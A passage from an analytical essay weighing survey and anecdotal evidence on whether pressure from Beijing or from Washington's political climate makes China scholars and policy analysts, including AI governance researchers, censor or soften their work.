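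If Millward is right, writing softer chapters would not have protected anyone, but staying out of the book would have helped. He had heard that American scholars were avoiding topics and pulling papers from collections because of what happened to him. He told them their fear was mostly unwarranted, but it was still affecting their work. His advice also dates from 2011, before China's 2021 sanctions over Xinjiang, which included a ban on Joanne Smith Finley, a Newcastle University academic who researches the Uyghurs, according to Varsity's *Cambridge academics express solidarity with Newcastle academic sanctioned over Uighur research*.

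Caution in China might also become the kind of habit Link described and affect what someone writes at home. Joshua Eisenman, who studies Chinese foreign policy at Notre Dame, told The Wire China that officials rarely change foreigners' views overnight, but gradually get them to avoid certain topics and phrases through patient explanation and incentives. Comparing a scholar's talk in Beijing with her English article on the same subject would not detect this, because she could have become more cautious in both. A researcher would have to follow her English articles over many years of visits, and allow for the possibility that they changed because she had learned more about China.

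### Op-eds and journal articles

Greitens and Truex report that all respondents objected to altering scholarly findings, but they were divided over colleagues who decline to write critical op-eds. One respondent wrote that high-profile op-eds are not a scholar's primary mission, and said they knew of no data showing that self-censorship of scholarship was a major problem.

Millward made a similar case in 2011. He wrote that newspapers seldom give scholars enough space to explain anything complicated, so a person of integrity may choose to publish only in journals. He also warned that media comment carries more risk, although he knew of only one scholar whom China had shut out merely for speaking to the media. Max Oidtmann, a historian at Georgetown's campus in Qatar, told The New Republic that when he was deciding how to publicize a book about the Dalai Lama, colleagues said he would be safe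 as long as he kept his arguments in the scholarly sphere. Some scholars evidently do prefer journals because they are safer.

A professor who never writes op-eds gives no reason for suspicion. It would be more telling if she regularly wrote them about tariffs but turned down every request to discuss Xinjiang, her own specialty. Even then, her published research might be entirely honest. But most voters and officials will never read it, so the defence is stronger for the scholarly literature than for public debate. It would also be weaker for think-tank analysts of Chinese AI policy, if they behave like the scholars, because writing for officials and the public is a large part of their job and they could hardly call it optional.

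### What a ban costs

One respondent wrote that some scholarly circles consider a place on the blacklist a "badge of honour". Varsity reported that 420 academics signed an open letter supporting Smith Finley when China sanctioned her. Millward told The New Republic that his blacklisting had been "pretty liberating". Even Stone Fish conceded in the same article that he had yet to meet an American academic who claimed that offending Beijing had ruined their career. If a ban does a critic more good than harm, she has less reason to soften her work than the accusers assume.

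Millward's 2011 account is much less cheerful. He wrote that institutions wanted to hush up his visa trouble, as if it were an embarrassing disease. Chinese authorities stopped a course he was due to co-teach at Fudan University in Shanghai. Georgetown refused to use its connection with the Communist Party's training school to help him. When he could travel again, he had to attend an interview with a Chinese official first. On one arrival in Beijing, a uniformed woman met him on the plane, led him to a room labelled "interrogation room", and let him go after fifteen minutes.

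Someone claiming to represent the Chinese embassy threatened Leibold's university over a project on Tibetan communities, and he describes constant online abuse and cyberattacks. Matthew Goodman of CSIS told VOA (2021) that the sanctions on MERICS would harm its researchers far more than a ban on travel to China alone.

Prestige also goes mostly to people who already have a reputation. A doctoral student who loses her field site can't count on 420 signatures, and if she leaves academia, journalists who interview professors are unlikely to reach her. Anastasya Lloyd-Damnjanovic, whose research Ruth's article cites, found that untenured faculty seemed more prone to self-censor.

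Link's ban freed him too, but he told The New Republic that before it he had worried about self-censorship "and cut corners", which suggests that he was constrained while he still had access.

### What time in China adds

Some scholars defend discretion by arguing that it lets them keep learning. One respondent argued that decades of good work usually make more difference than one sensational piece that gets a scholar shut out. Researchers in China learn things they could not find online. Junior archive staff privately told some respondents that files supposedly being digitized were available, but not to foreigners. Millward learned from several Chinese contacts how the security services had come to notice the Xinjiang book.

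Readers benefit from what scholars learn through access only if it gets into print, or at least improves the judgments scholars publish. A scholar who keeps her access by never publishing what she learns helps herself more than her readers. Visits can also mislead scholars, as Holz found on his escorted research trip.

Other respondents thought visits mattered less than before. One said scholars could do very good work without going to the mainland. Another said collecting and analysing online text had made researchers more adventurous, because they no longer needed anyone's permission. Leibold works from public Chinese-language documents, has tenure and has no family in China. He says this makes it easier for him to write about Xinjiang and Tibet than it is for colleagues who do long fieldwork.

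Those colleagues presumably know things that Leibold can't find in documents, but they don't necessarily judge Chinese policy better. Comparing the two groups' past predictions with what happened would help show whether they do. The respondents were giving advice to other researchers and did not try to measure the benefit.

### Has repression made scholarship more critical?

Several respondents even suggested that repression had made scholarship more critical of the Party. They reasoned that a forbidden subject attracts researchers because the government must have something important to hide. The claim is plausible, since the journals contain plenty of harsh work on China, including on Xinjiang.

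Another respondent pointed out that readers can count the critical articles that appeared, but not the ones that nobody submitted. Greitens and Truex agree that their data are inconclusive, though they think the answers suggest that political constraints stop some projects.

In a hypothetical example, scholars would have written 100 articles without repression, 60 of them critical of the Party. Repression deters 20 of the critical articles but makes other scholars curious enough to write 10 new critical ones. Readers now find 50 critical articles out of 90, more than half, and may well conclude that nobody is afraid. Yet the critical share has fallen from 60 per cent to about 56. The respondents are right only if curiosity adds more critical articles than fear removes, and nobody can see the articles that fear removes.

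A better test would start before publication. Researchers could collect dissertation proposals, grant applications and conference programmes, track which projects were published, and ask the scholars behind the others what happened. This would still miss ideas that people dropped before writing anything down, so it would also help to compare scholars with high and low access dependence who wrote about the same question in the same years, and to have readers rate the articles without knowing who wrote them.

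The comparison would also need a measure of the Party's behavior. China has become more repressive under Xi Jinping, so honest scholarship should have become more critical even if fear and curiosity had no effect. An article can be harsher than anything its author wrote ten years ago and still be milder than her evidence supports. Truex suggested on The China Project's podcast that another possible cause is the political climate in the United States, which may have made it difficult to publish anything positive, or even neutral, about the Party.

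## The case that pressure to sound tough on China is stronger

Some analysts think the American political climate now distorts writing about China more than fear of Beijing does. An analyst in Washington who offends the Chinese government may lose a visa she rarely uses. If she seems too sympathetic to Beijing, she may lose a government job, a grant or her reputation for good judgment.

The main evidence comes from *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024), a study of the American foreign policy community based on a survey of 495 professionals and interviews with 55. Truex had already studied how the Chinese authorities put pressure on scholars, and Cerny came to the project from the Carter Center, a nonprofit that works on peace. The paper still seems to be a draft, since the abstract in Rutgers University's announcement of Truex's March 2026 talk (*Under Pressure*, 2026) was almost the same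 as in the December 2024 version.

### How many people felt pressure

Cerny and Truex collected the names of staff and associates from the websites of 102 American think tanks and other nongovernmental organizations. Between August and October 2023 they emailed 7,841 people up to three times each, and 6.3 per cent completed the survey. Only 27 per cent of respondents had expertise on East Asia, so most were not China specialists, and only 31 called themselves Republicans. People who had felt pressure over China might have been more likely to respond, or less likely. Those who had left the field because of such pressure were not on the lists.

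At the end of the survey, Cerny and Truex asked whether respondents or their colleagues had ever experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Of the 495 respondents, 108 (21.8 per cent) said yes. The abstract rounds this up to "roughly one fourth" and describes it as pressure to sound more hawkish, but the question did not specify a direction. About 75 people described what had happened, and 60 of them reported pressure to be tougher on China. If the same proportion held for everyone who said yes, about 17 per cent of the sample had experienced hawkish pressure or knew a colleague who had.

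A minority of respondents reported pressure. About 34 per cent of the quarter with the least confrontational views reported it, compared with 16 per cent of the most confrontational quarter. Women and Asian and Black professionals also reported it more often.

### What happened when people gave their names

The survey also contained an experiment. Before asking about China, Cerny and Truex told a random group of respondents that their answers were anonymous and asked the rest to type in their names. If people hide moderate views when others can identify them, the named group should have sounded more hawkish.

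Overall, respondents who gave their names did not clearly sound tougher on China. Cerny and Truex had also predicted a larger effect among junior staff, but found none. Senior people who gave their names rated China about five points colder on a 100-point scale, which is odd because senior interviewees mostly said they felt little pressure.

Among respondents who had reported pressure, those who gave their names were more likely than those who did not to say that the United States must contain China quickly and should defend Taiwan against an invasion. The effects were about a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a survey of this kind. Other respondents showed no consistent difference.

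Cerny and Truex call these estimates exploratory. The group was small, and its members answered the question about pressure after the researchers had asked some of them for their names, which could have affected who said yes. Some respondents quit when asked for a name, and they tended to have more favourable views of China. Cerny and Truex argue that these departures make the effect look smaller than it is. But losing some of its milder members could also make the named group look more hawkish, even if nobody changed an answer.

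However, the experiment only weakly reproduced the pressures of Washington. Only the two researchers could see the names, and both were publicly associated with less confrontational views. An analyst who talks tough in front of a Senate committee has little reason to do so for Rory Truex and his colleague. The lack of an overall effect is therefore poor evidence that people speak freely in Congress.

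### Is there a consensus to conform to?

Most respondents disliked the Chinese government's behaviour. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), their average feeling towards China was 33. They disagreed much more about what to do. These are the answers of the anonymous group, in per cent, after Cerny and Truex adjusted for the small number of Republicans:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
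|---|---|---|---|
| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3 | 4 | 93 |
| Engagement with China was a failure in the long run | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| US and allied security is in jeopardy without rapid action to contain China | 34 | 23 | 43 |
| The US military should defend Taiwan if China invades | 57 | 19 | 24 |
| The US should cooperate with China on shared concerns | 78 | 9 | 13 |

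Cerny and Truex conclude that there is no rigid consensus. One of their interviewees thought people agreed on the diagnosis but not on the prescription. Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made much the same point to The Wire China. He saw "a consensus of concern" but also years of open argument over outbound investment, Huawei and TikTok, and he doubted that groupthink was a danger.

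Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, reached a similar conclusion with different data. In December 2022 they asked 1,270 American experts and 1,931 members of the public how far the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, threatened American interests, on a scale from 0 to 6. Policymakers from the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations rated the threat 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than think-tank researchers, academics and the public, whose averages were close to neutral. Republican policymakers rated it about a point higher than Democratic ones. East Asia experts rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than other experts.

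Lin and Ralston measured opinions about one Chinese programme and did not ask about pressure, but their results suggest a possible source of it. Think-tank researchers write for policymakers, who were considerably more worried about the programme than the researchers were. An analyst who reports her own view may therefore strike these readers as complacent.

Published work also provides some evidence. Lin and Ralston cite an analysis by Neil Ketchley and colleagues of American think-tank reports on the Belt and Road in the Middle East and North Africa. Ketchley's team found that analysts described the initiative superficially and then declared that China threatened key American interests in the region, although by several measures the initiative had only a modest impact there. One of the team's explanations is that analysts repeat each other's claims uncritically. If so, an analyst who feels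 no pressure and believes what they write can still exaggerate a threat.

### How the pressure works

Direct orders seem to be rare. One survey respondent refused when superiors at a think tank wanted a paper to present China as a greater threat than the respondent believed it was. An interviewee's boss censored a piece for being too critical of current China policy. But most participants felt able to speak their minds at work, partly because people tend to join organizations that share their views. Some of the selection for shared views may therefore happen during hiring, which a survey of current staff would miss.

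More often, people worried about their next job. Interviewees said colleagues who hoped to serve in government chose their words carefully, while those without such hopes spoke freely. Senior colleagues told younger ones to guard their reputations, and one respondent had heard advice not to look like a "panda-hugger". Funders added to the pressure. One interviewee said they first want to know whether an applicant influences policy, which depends on getting along with policymakers.

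Congress is both an audience for China analysts and a source of suspicion toward them. In *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China* (Berris, Costigan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier survey for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, one respondent complained that many legislators attribute any attempt at complexity to "a soft hand or a soft head". Another said China scholars were afraid that their publications and opinions might cause them trouble inside the United States.

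Security clearances could also have an effect. Many government jobs require one, and applicants have to report foreign contacts and travel. None of the people Cerny and Truex quote mentions a clearance, so this is a guess, but the requirement probably discourages meetings with Chinese officials more than it changes what anyone writes. Applicants would also have to explain time spent in China, which China scholars regard as a qualification. In their summary of the study, Cerny and Truex report that many Asian and Chinese American interviewees thought others undervalued their knowledge of China or considered it compromising. One interviewee had received death threats from members of the public over their positions on China policy.

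The most common response was to change their vocabulary. Several people said that they or their organizations avoided the word "engagement", and one respondent wrote that using "cooperation" marks a person as marginal. An analyst who thinks American and Chinese institutes should share methods for testing AI models would have trouble making her case without the word "cooperation".

Cerny and Truex also describe what they call discourse mirroring, in which a speaker starts with the audience's worries so that they will listen to a milder argument. One interviewee opens by saying that China is a challenge. The interviewee believes this, so saying it isn't self-censorship, but a listener who remembers only the opening will think the speaker is more hawkish than they are.

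One interviewee called the overall effect *hawkflation*, meaning that people come across as tougher on China than they are. The interviewee guessed that colleagues exaggerate their hawkishness by about two points on a ten-point scale when discussing China in general, and by much less on specific issues. Nobody has measured this, but if the guess is roughly right, people in Washington will overestimate how hawkish their colleagues are and adjust to a consensus that barely exists. Cerny and Truex suspect that this happens but admit that it is hard to prove.

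Uncertainty also makes the alarming view safer to express. One interviewee recalled a campaign against American cities that bought metro cars from a Chinese state company, which argued that the cars could be used for spying. The interviewee thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. An analyst who plays down such a risk will look foolish if she is wrong, but people seldom blame an analyst for warning of something that never happened. The same problem arises with Chinese AI, since nobody can rule out a secret project from public documents.

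### Accusations against AI researchers

There doesn't seem to be a publicly documented case of an AI safety or AI governance researcher who lost a job, a grant or a clearance over contacts with China. Such a case could easily stay hidden, because an employer who prefers another candidate doesn't have to explain why. But politicians and commentators have made accusations, and some of the politicians have asked for investigations.

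The clearest example is the criticism of a panel on AI's existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. The speakers included Max Tegmark and David Krueger, two researchers from North American universities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from AI* (2026). Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined online. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that Americans should not partner with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in these discussions. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen also objected to the Chinese scientists,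 according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

An editorial against cooperation is ordinary disagreement, and analysts who publish on policy have to expect it. These critics also mainly targeted Sanders, who was well able to answer them. He said that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together too. A junior researcher who organized a similar meeting would have less protection.

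Six weeks later, on 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate what he called Chinese-led efforts to manipulate American policy on data centres (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). In the request, he mentioned the Sanders event and called two of the four panellists Chinese government affiliates, according to New Kerala's *US Senator seeks probe into China-linked AI campaign* (2026).

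In July six members of the House sent the department a similar letter, released by the Office of Representative Gooden (2026). They asked whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to disclose it. They relied on a Bitcoin Policy Institute report that described campaigns by Chinese and Russian state media against American data centres and export controls. They also cited OpenAI on Chinese-linked influence operations in the American AI debate. They did not name any AI safety researcher. But someone who opposes a data centre or an export control for her own reasons now shares a conclusion with Chinese state media, and she may worry that others will wrongly infer a link to China.

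AI governance researchers have faced the foreign-agent charge before, over European rather than Chinese influence. In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organizations that tried to influence American AI policy had failed to register. He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. It had lobbied federal lawmakers and officials and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Like the letters of 2026, his request did not establish that anyone had broken the law.

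Researchers in other fields have come under closer scrutiny over their ties to China. The House Select Committee on China wrote to NASA and the FBI that a Stanford professor's joint publications with Chinese institutions may have violated a law that bars NASA-funded researchers from bilateral work with Chinese entities. That case concerns federal research money, not opinions about Chinese policy, and an analyst who only reads Chinese regulations or attends a dialogue would not normally face the same legal risk.

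Accusations can deter people even when they have no further consequences, as Link argued about unexplained arrests in China. An AI researcher can't know which meeting a senator will mention next. The comparison is limited because American critics usually say in public what they object to, and the people they accuse can reply. Some conservatives think the accusations go too far. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that telling Americans who oppose AI that the Chinese Communist Party paid for their opinions was "not a winning political message", according to Domino Theory. It is not known whether any AI researcher has turned down a meeting or softened a recommendation because of the attacks.

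### Which pressure is stronger?

Cerny and Truex did not ask their respondents to compare Washington with Beijing. Berris and colleagues came closer in December 2020, when they received answers from 82 American think tanks, university centres and nonprofits that work on China. About 66 per cent said the American political climate had affected their work greatly or moderately, and roughly three quarters said the same of China's. But when it came to specific problems, 26 organizations reported that polarized American policy and rhetoric had directly harmed their work, while 17 mentioned trouble getting visas or permission to go to China. Which country appears to have the stronger effect therefore depends on the question. An effect on an organization's work also need not involve self-censorship, and one organization called American concern about competition with China a boon.

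The climate in Washington has also changed since Cerny and Truex's survey. Some of their interviewees already thought groupthink had peaked in 2022 or early 2023. According to Responsible Statecraft, Gallup found that China's favourability among Americans rose by 19 points between 2023 and 2026. In April 2026 Politico reported that Trump administration officials were under orders not to "rock the boat" with Beijing before the president's visit. In *Fear and Loathing Among the China Hawks*, Drezner (2026) describes how uncomfortable this was for the administration's hawks. Bessent, one of the two officials who enforced the order, criticized Sanders that same month for inviting Chinese scientists, so there was evidently pressure against talking to Chinese academics as well as pressure on officials not to be too tough on China.

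Even in 2023, there was also some pressure to criticize China less. A few of Cerny and Truex's respondents said others had asked them to tone down their criticism. One described an unwritten expectation in international development that people would support cooperation on health and climate, and another felt that people on the left treated any criticism of China as dangerous to Asian Americans. Hawks recalled being the outsiders when free trade was popular.

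Which pressure is stronger therefore depends on the analyst. A historian who needs a provincial archive and does not want a government job has more reason to worry about Beijing, while a congressional adviser who never travels to China has more reason to worry about Washington. Someone who hopes to join an administration and also takes part in unofficial dialogues has reason to worry about both.

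The two pressures would cancel out only if they distorted the same judgment by the same amount, which is unlikely. Suppose the analyst in Boston learns that large Chinese companies take the government's AI safety tests seriously, but that the regulator has no staff to check the results. She doesn't tell congressional staff how seriously the companies take the tests, because she is afraid of sounding naive, and she doesn't mention the regulator's lack of staff at a workshop in Shanghai, because she wants to be invited back. Both groups will read her published report, so she leaves out both findings. The report may seem balanced, but readers will learn less from it than either audience could have learned from her in person.

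## What surveys of China scholars have found

The debate about self-censorship relied mostly on anecdotes until 2018, when Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex sent a questionnaire to nearly 2,000 China scholars. Since then, researchers have also surveyed teachers of Chinese politics in the United States and China specialists in Britain and Japan. These surveys provide rough estimates of how often Chinese authorities obstruct foreign research and how many scholars have changed their plans because of it, but much less evidence about whether any scholar published a softer judgment than they held.

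### What happened to scholars before 2018

Greitens and Truex surveyed social scientists who study China but work outside the mainland. They took names from Association for Asian Studies members, conference programmes, ten years of *The China Quarterly*, the PhD-level staff of major think tanks and a list of female China experts. In May 2018 they emailed 1,967 people in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong, and 562 (28.6 per cent) completed the survey. Almost two-thirds of the respondents worked in the United States, and about two-thirds were political scientists or historians. Roughly one in eight were Chinese citizens, based on how the separate figures for citizens and non-citizens average out.

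The questionnaire listed 13 kinds of *repressive experience*, the researchers' term for incidents such as a visa refusal, denied access to an archive, questioning by police or pressure on a colleague. Respondents ticked those they had gone through in the past ten years.

About 5 per cent of the scholars who were not Chinese citizens reported difficulty getting a visa. (A table in the article gives 6.4 per cent, perhaps because it also counts people who thought they were on a blacklist.) Only six people reported an outright refusal. Twelve believed China had banned them, and another 14 weren't sure. The authorities had questioned about 9 per cent of the sample and contacted a Chinese colleague or friend of 12 per cent. Archives had denied entry or material to 26 per cent of the scholars who use them, and to 41 per cent of the historians. Among researchers who rely on interviews or on observing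 people, 17 per cent reported that someone had pulled out without a proper explanation.

Greitens and Truex call these repressive experiences "rare but real". Most types of experience were rare individually, but about four in ten respondents had had at least one, while 57 per cent reported none.

The incidents also varied widely in seriousness. One scholar whom the authorities had questioned met the local police for lunch or tea every three or four months to report on the fieldwork. Another spent three days under guard in a hotel while security staff asked about the scholar's research and threatened to block the scholar from leaving mainland China. Some incidents may not have been political at all. A historian who had met resistance at several archives thought the reason could be the topic, a general distrust of foreigners, or the extra work visitors make for staff.

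Scholars who spent more time in China had more trouble there. The authorities had questioned 21 per cent of the anthropologists but fewer than 4 per cent of the economists, who do less fieldwork. Scholars with visa problems were more likely than others to study ethnicity, religion or human rights, though some studied the environment or gender. Many scholars of religion and human rights had had no trouble.

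The exact percentages are uncertain because more than 70 per cent of the people invited did not complete the survey. Scholars who had had visa trouble had a reason to take part, but frightened scholars may have been wary of an emailed link that identified the recipient. If none of the people who did not complete the survey had ever had visa trouble, the true rate among those invited would be about 1.5 per cent instead of 5, but it could also be higher than 5.

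### What scholars changed

Many more respondents had changed their research than had met with the police. Of the respondents, 48.9 per cent had described a project in different words while in China, 23.7 per cent had shifted a project's focus to something less sensitive, and 15.5 per cent had decided not to pursue a project because of its sensitivity. Only 1.6 per cent had published anonymously.

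The largest of these numbers is the least worrying. A scholar might tell a county official that she studies "local governance" and still publish an article on how the county suppresses protests, so nothing is withheld from her readers. The 15.5 per cent who dropped a project are the clearest case of topic avoidance, though we don't know how many of them did it to protect people in China. A shift of focus is harder to interpret, because it may remove the most important part of a project or be a sensible response to the closure of an archive.

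Graduate students were about as likely as full professors to have dropped a project (16.6 against 14.4 per cent) and about twice as likely to have shifted a project's focus (38.0 against 19.8 per cent), even though the question about these changes covered a scholar's whole career and the students had barely started theirs. Only 42 graduate students answered, so these figures are shaky, but they fit the view that people with more to lose take more care.

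Chinese citizens working abroad reported fewer archive refusals than other scholars (4.3 per cent against 16.2), yet more of them had changed a project to make it safer (34.7 per cent against 22.1). Something other than past refusals evidently made them cautious. Several respondents mentioned the greater risks for people with Chinese citizenship or family in China.

Respondents thought their colleagues changed their behaviour more than they themselves did. A third of respondents knew somebody who had dropped a project. This could mean that people under-report their own behaviour, but dozens of respondents can also be referring to the same well-known case.

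Most respondents agreed that self-censorship is a problem in the China field. Greitens and Truex give the share as 68 per cent in their introduction and 70 per cent when discussing the results, without explaining the difference. The figure measures opinion about the field, not how many people censor themselves. Respondents' disagreements about protecting informants and writing op-eds also showed that they meant different things by "self-censorship", and Greitens and Truex say their data can't separate these meanings.

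### Pressure from China and pressure from careers

The survey also asked how much various pressures affected respondents' research and publications. Twenty per cent called political pressure from China "very important", compared with 41 per cent for the demands of tenure and promotion and 35 per cent for funding.

This finding is some of the best evidence supporting the scholars' defenders. If a professor avoids a subject, the most likely reason may be that a good journal wouldn't publish the article. Cerny and Truex later heard something similar from American foreign policy professionals, who worried more about their next job than about direct orders.

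These results may understate Chinese pressure, however. Every academic needs a job, but only some work on subjects that Beijing cares about, so an average over all 562 respondents will make Chinese pressure look small even if it strongly affects a minority. Career pressure and Chinese pressure also overlap. If an archive closes, an assistant professor who needs three more articles for tenure might switch to a subject with better data. She could honestly name tenure as the reason, although the closed archive made her old subject unpublishable.

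Eight per cent of respondents believed that political concerns had affected a funding decision, nearly always at an outside grant-maker rather than their own university. Eighteen per cent had a publication censored in China, and more than a third of these were not told in advance. Readers of the Chinese edition then get a softer text that the author may not know about.

### Japan in 2025

The most useful follow-up is *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, in which Asei Ito of the University of Tokyo and three colleagues adapted the 2018 questionnaire for Japan. In March 2025 they reached 574 researchers and received 362 valid responses, a 63.1 per cent response rate. Of those who responded, 27.1 per cent reported at least one obstacle to their research in the past ten years. The high response rate limits how much non-response could distort this result. Even if every non-respondent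 had met no obstacles, the rate among all 574 researchers would still be about 17 per cent.

The most common obstacles were that the authorities had approached respondents' Chinese acquaintances (7.7 per cent) and that archives had refused respondents access (7.5 per cent). About 3 per cent reported physical threats or a temporary detention. Separately, 21.8 per cent had been censored or given instructions when they presented or published their work in China.

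Two respondents described being warned in Japan. A diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Tokyo, who had known one of them for decades, told the scholar through a mutual acquaintance that the scholar's topic could harm relations between the two countries. Another diplomat listed places the other respondent had been and people they had met, and said that China disliked the respondent's public statements in Japan. These accounts show that some officials pay attention to what scholars say at home, but they don't refute Millward's view that English-language academic work is safe, since neither concerns an English-language article.

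Japanese scholars reported fewer adaptations than the 2018 sample. The most common, reported by 24.9 per cent, was not naming Chinese collaborators or sources in print, a form of source protection. Another 16.6 per cent had described their research in different words, 13.8 per cent had changed a focus or method, and 10.5 per cent had abandoned a project or publication.

About half of the Japanese scholars surveyed worked in history, literature or philosophy, and 14.4 per cent studied the tenth century or earlier. Few officials object to what foreigners write about subjects such as Tang poetry. Political scientists, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists reported considerably more adaptation than specialists in literature and philosophy. The results therefore don't establish that China treats Japanese scholars more gently or that these scholars are braver.

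Economists and business scholars only partly fit this pattern. Only 8.3 per cent had heard from the authorities that their work was sensitive, but 13.9 per cent had experienced interrogation, detention, pressure or a similar direct threat, one of the highest rates in the survey. Ito's team suspects that this is because Japanese scholars traditionally interview people in Chinese localities. Several respondents also worried about the Party's campaign to promote a bright future for the Chinese economy, which encourages analysts to be optimistic. This comes closer than anything else in the survey to pressure on analysts to soften their conclusions, although nobody checked whether Japanese forecasts had become more optimistic.

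The survey included a new question about China's detention of scholars. One case well known to Japanese academics is that of Nobuo Iwatani, a Hokkaido University historian whom China's Ministry of State Security detained in 2019, according to Swissinfo's *Why Swiss China scholars can’t build the China expertise they need*. Asked whether such cases had influenced their choice of topics, 23.2 per cent of respondents said to some degree and 8.8 per cent said significantly. The shares for methods and for where to publish were only slightly lower. Around three in ten were therefore influenced by what had happened to other people, which is how Link thought deterrence worked.

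Ito and his colleagues also found that 43.2 per cent of respondents who supervise graduate students had advised students to consider political sensitivity or to reconsider a topic because of it. The figure was 58.3 per cent in sociology and anthropology and 24.1 per cent in literature. Such advice may be sound, and the question didn't distinguish warnings to protect interviewees from suggestions to study something else. Some supervisors were thinking of Chinese students who planned to go home and would need to present their work there. But when a supervisor talks a student out of a topic, the project ends before there is a proposal. A survey of established scholars thirty years later would miss this effect, because the former student would be a specialist in another subject who had never felt any pressure.

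### Two smaller surveys

For *Teaching Chinese Politics in the “New Cold War”*, Sara Newland of Smith College asked American teachers about their courses rather than their research. Her team found 510 people who taught Chinese or East Asian politics at four-year colleges and received 169 responses between June and August 2022. Of the 144 people who answered the question about personal consequences, 90 reported no problems in the previous five years.

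Fifty teachers worried that their course content might keep them from getting a visa, but only two had had difficulty getting one. Forty-seven feared that students might report on them to Chinese officials, while four believed that a student had done so. Asian teachers were more worried than white teachers. On campus, respondents reported more pressure from the American government than from the Chinese government, mainly through visa trouble for Chinese students and investigations of researchers with Chinese ties.

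UK-China Transparency, a British charity, circulated a questionnaire in 2024 among China specialists at British universities and received 50 responses. Its report, *Cold Crisis*, appeared in August 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *China’s campus repression being ‘partially replicated’ in UK* (2025), 58 per cent agreed that work on sensitive topics makes it harder to get or keep a visa for fieldwork, and 12 per cent disagreed. About three-quarters of the respondents taught Chinese students, and 11 per cent of those, or about four people, had altered their teaching to avoid tension or silence in class.

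According to JURIST's *Report reveals Chinese influence on UK schools and students* (2025), 40 per cent of respondents knew Chinese students or staff who had received warnings or felt threatened over their activities on campus. JURIST also wrote that the prospect of a visa refusal was a primary motive for speaking favourably of the Chinese government. If many respondents said this about themselves, it would be the most direct admission of softening in any of the surveys, but JURIST gave no figure for it. The 58 per cent who believed that criticism endangers visas had not necessarily praised Beijing to get one.

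The British respondents also disagreed considerably with one another. The Guardian's *UK academics studying topics sensitive to China face harassment, survey finds* (2025) reported that 38 per cent thought their universities' concern about relations with China made original research on sensitive issues harder, while 46 per cent did not. One respondent suggested that a strongly anti-Chinese stance could also stifle people who want to discuss nuance. The Chinese embassy called the report groundless. The 50 respondents were self-selected, and these accounts do not give the number of people who received the questionnaire, so the percentages are best read as a record of what some British specialists have experienced.

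| Survey | Year and sample | Response rate | Incidents | Adaptations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greitens and Truex | 2018; 562 China scholars, mostly in the US | 28.6% of 1,967 | Visa difficulty 5%; questioned 9%; archive refusal 26% of users | Different description in China 48.9%; shifted focus 23.7%; dropped a project 15.5% |
| Newland | 2022; 169 US teachers of Chinese politics | 33% of 510 | 2 people had visa difficulty; 4 thought students had reported on them | 5 people changed course content to protect students in China |
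| UK-China Transparency | 2024, published 2025; 50 China specialists in Britain | Not reported | 40% knew Chinese students or staff who were warned or felt threatened | 11% of those teaching Chinese students altered their teaching |
| *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* | 2025; 362 China scholars in Japan | 63.1% of 574 | Any research obstacle 27.1% | Hid collaborators or sources 24.9%; changed focus or method 13.8%; abandoned work 10.5% |

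The rows do not form a trend because the teams asked different people different questions. Even the Japanese and 2018 surveys, which share many questions, had respondents from very different mixes of disciplines.

### How the 2018 figures have aged

Truex himself no longer relies on the 2018 numbers. In January 2024 he wrote that the project's "shelf life" had been cut short. The pandemic halted research in 2020, and China's quarantine rules kept most foreign researchers out until the end of 2022. When the country reopened, researchers could face heavy penalties under new national security rules just for collecting or sending data, and foreigners had lost access to some Chinese databases. Truex wrote that scholars no longer knew where the boundaries were and would have to test them again.

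Conditions have changed further since then. Swissinfo describes a series of Chinese laws that restrict the transfer of data abroad, including regulations that came into force in 2025. A team that runs a survey in China may now need a security assessment before taking the results out of the country. Simona Grano, a China specialist at the University of Zurich, told Swissinfo that people in China had become less willing to talk to foreigners. She moved from environmental governance to China-Taiwan relations in 2016, then gradually reduced her engagement with the mainland. Her new subject is, if anything, more sensitive, so a survey question about moving to safer topics would not capture these changes.

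Long detentions of foreign scholars were not routine in 2018, and Greitens and Truex found none in their data. They added a note of concern after China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, that December. Scholars at Risk's letter *Release U.S. Citizen & Scholar Min Zin* (2026) urges the Chinese authorities to free an American scholar, presumably the Myanmar specialist whom police in Kunming detained in June. That same month, researchers, journalists and people from industry held a workshop in Berlin on new risks in research on China, according to ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026). The workshop is a sign that people are still worried, but it doesn't measure how often they get into trouble.

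A new survey might not show an increase in incidents even if conditions had become much worse. Only 35.1 per cent of the Japanese respondents had made a research trip to mainland China since January 2020. Scholars who don't go can't have interviews there cancelled, so incident rates fall when fewer of them travel. Some may stay away because they expect such incidents.

In a Sinica podcast episode about the survey, Truex said he had expected the 2018 data to show a jump in incidents after Xi Jinping took power in 2012. Respondents did feel that things had got worse, but the dated incidents showed a clear increase only in refusals of archival material. Most kinds of incident were so rare, though, that random variation could have hidden a moderate rise.

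### Why more scholars are afraid than have had trouble

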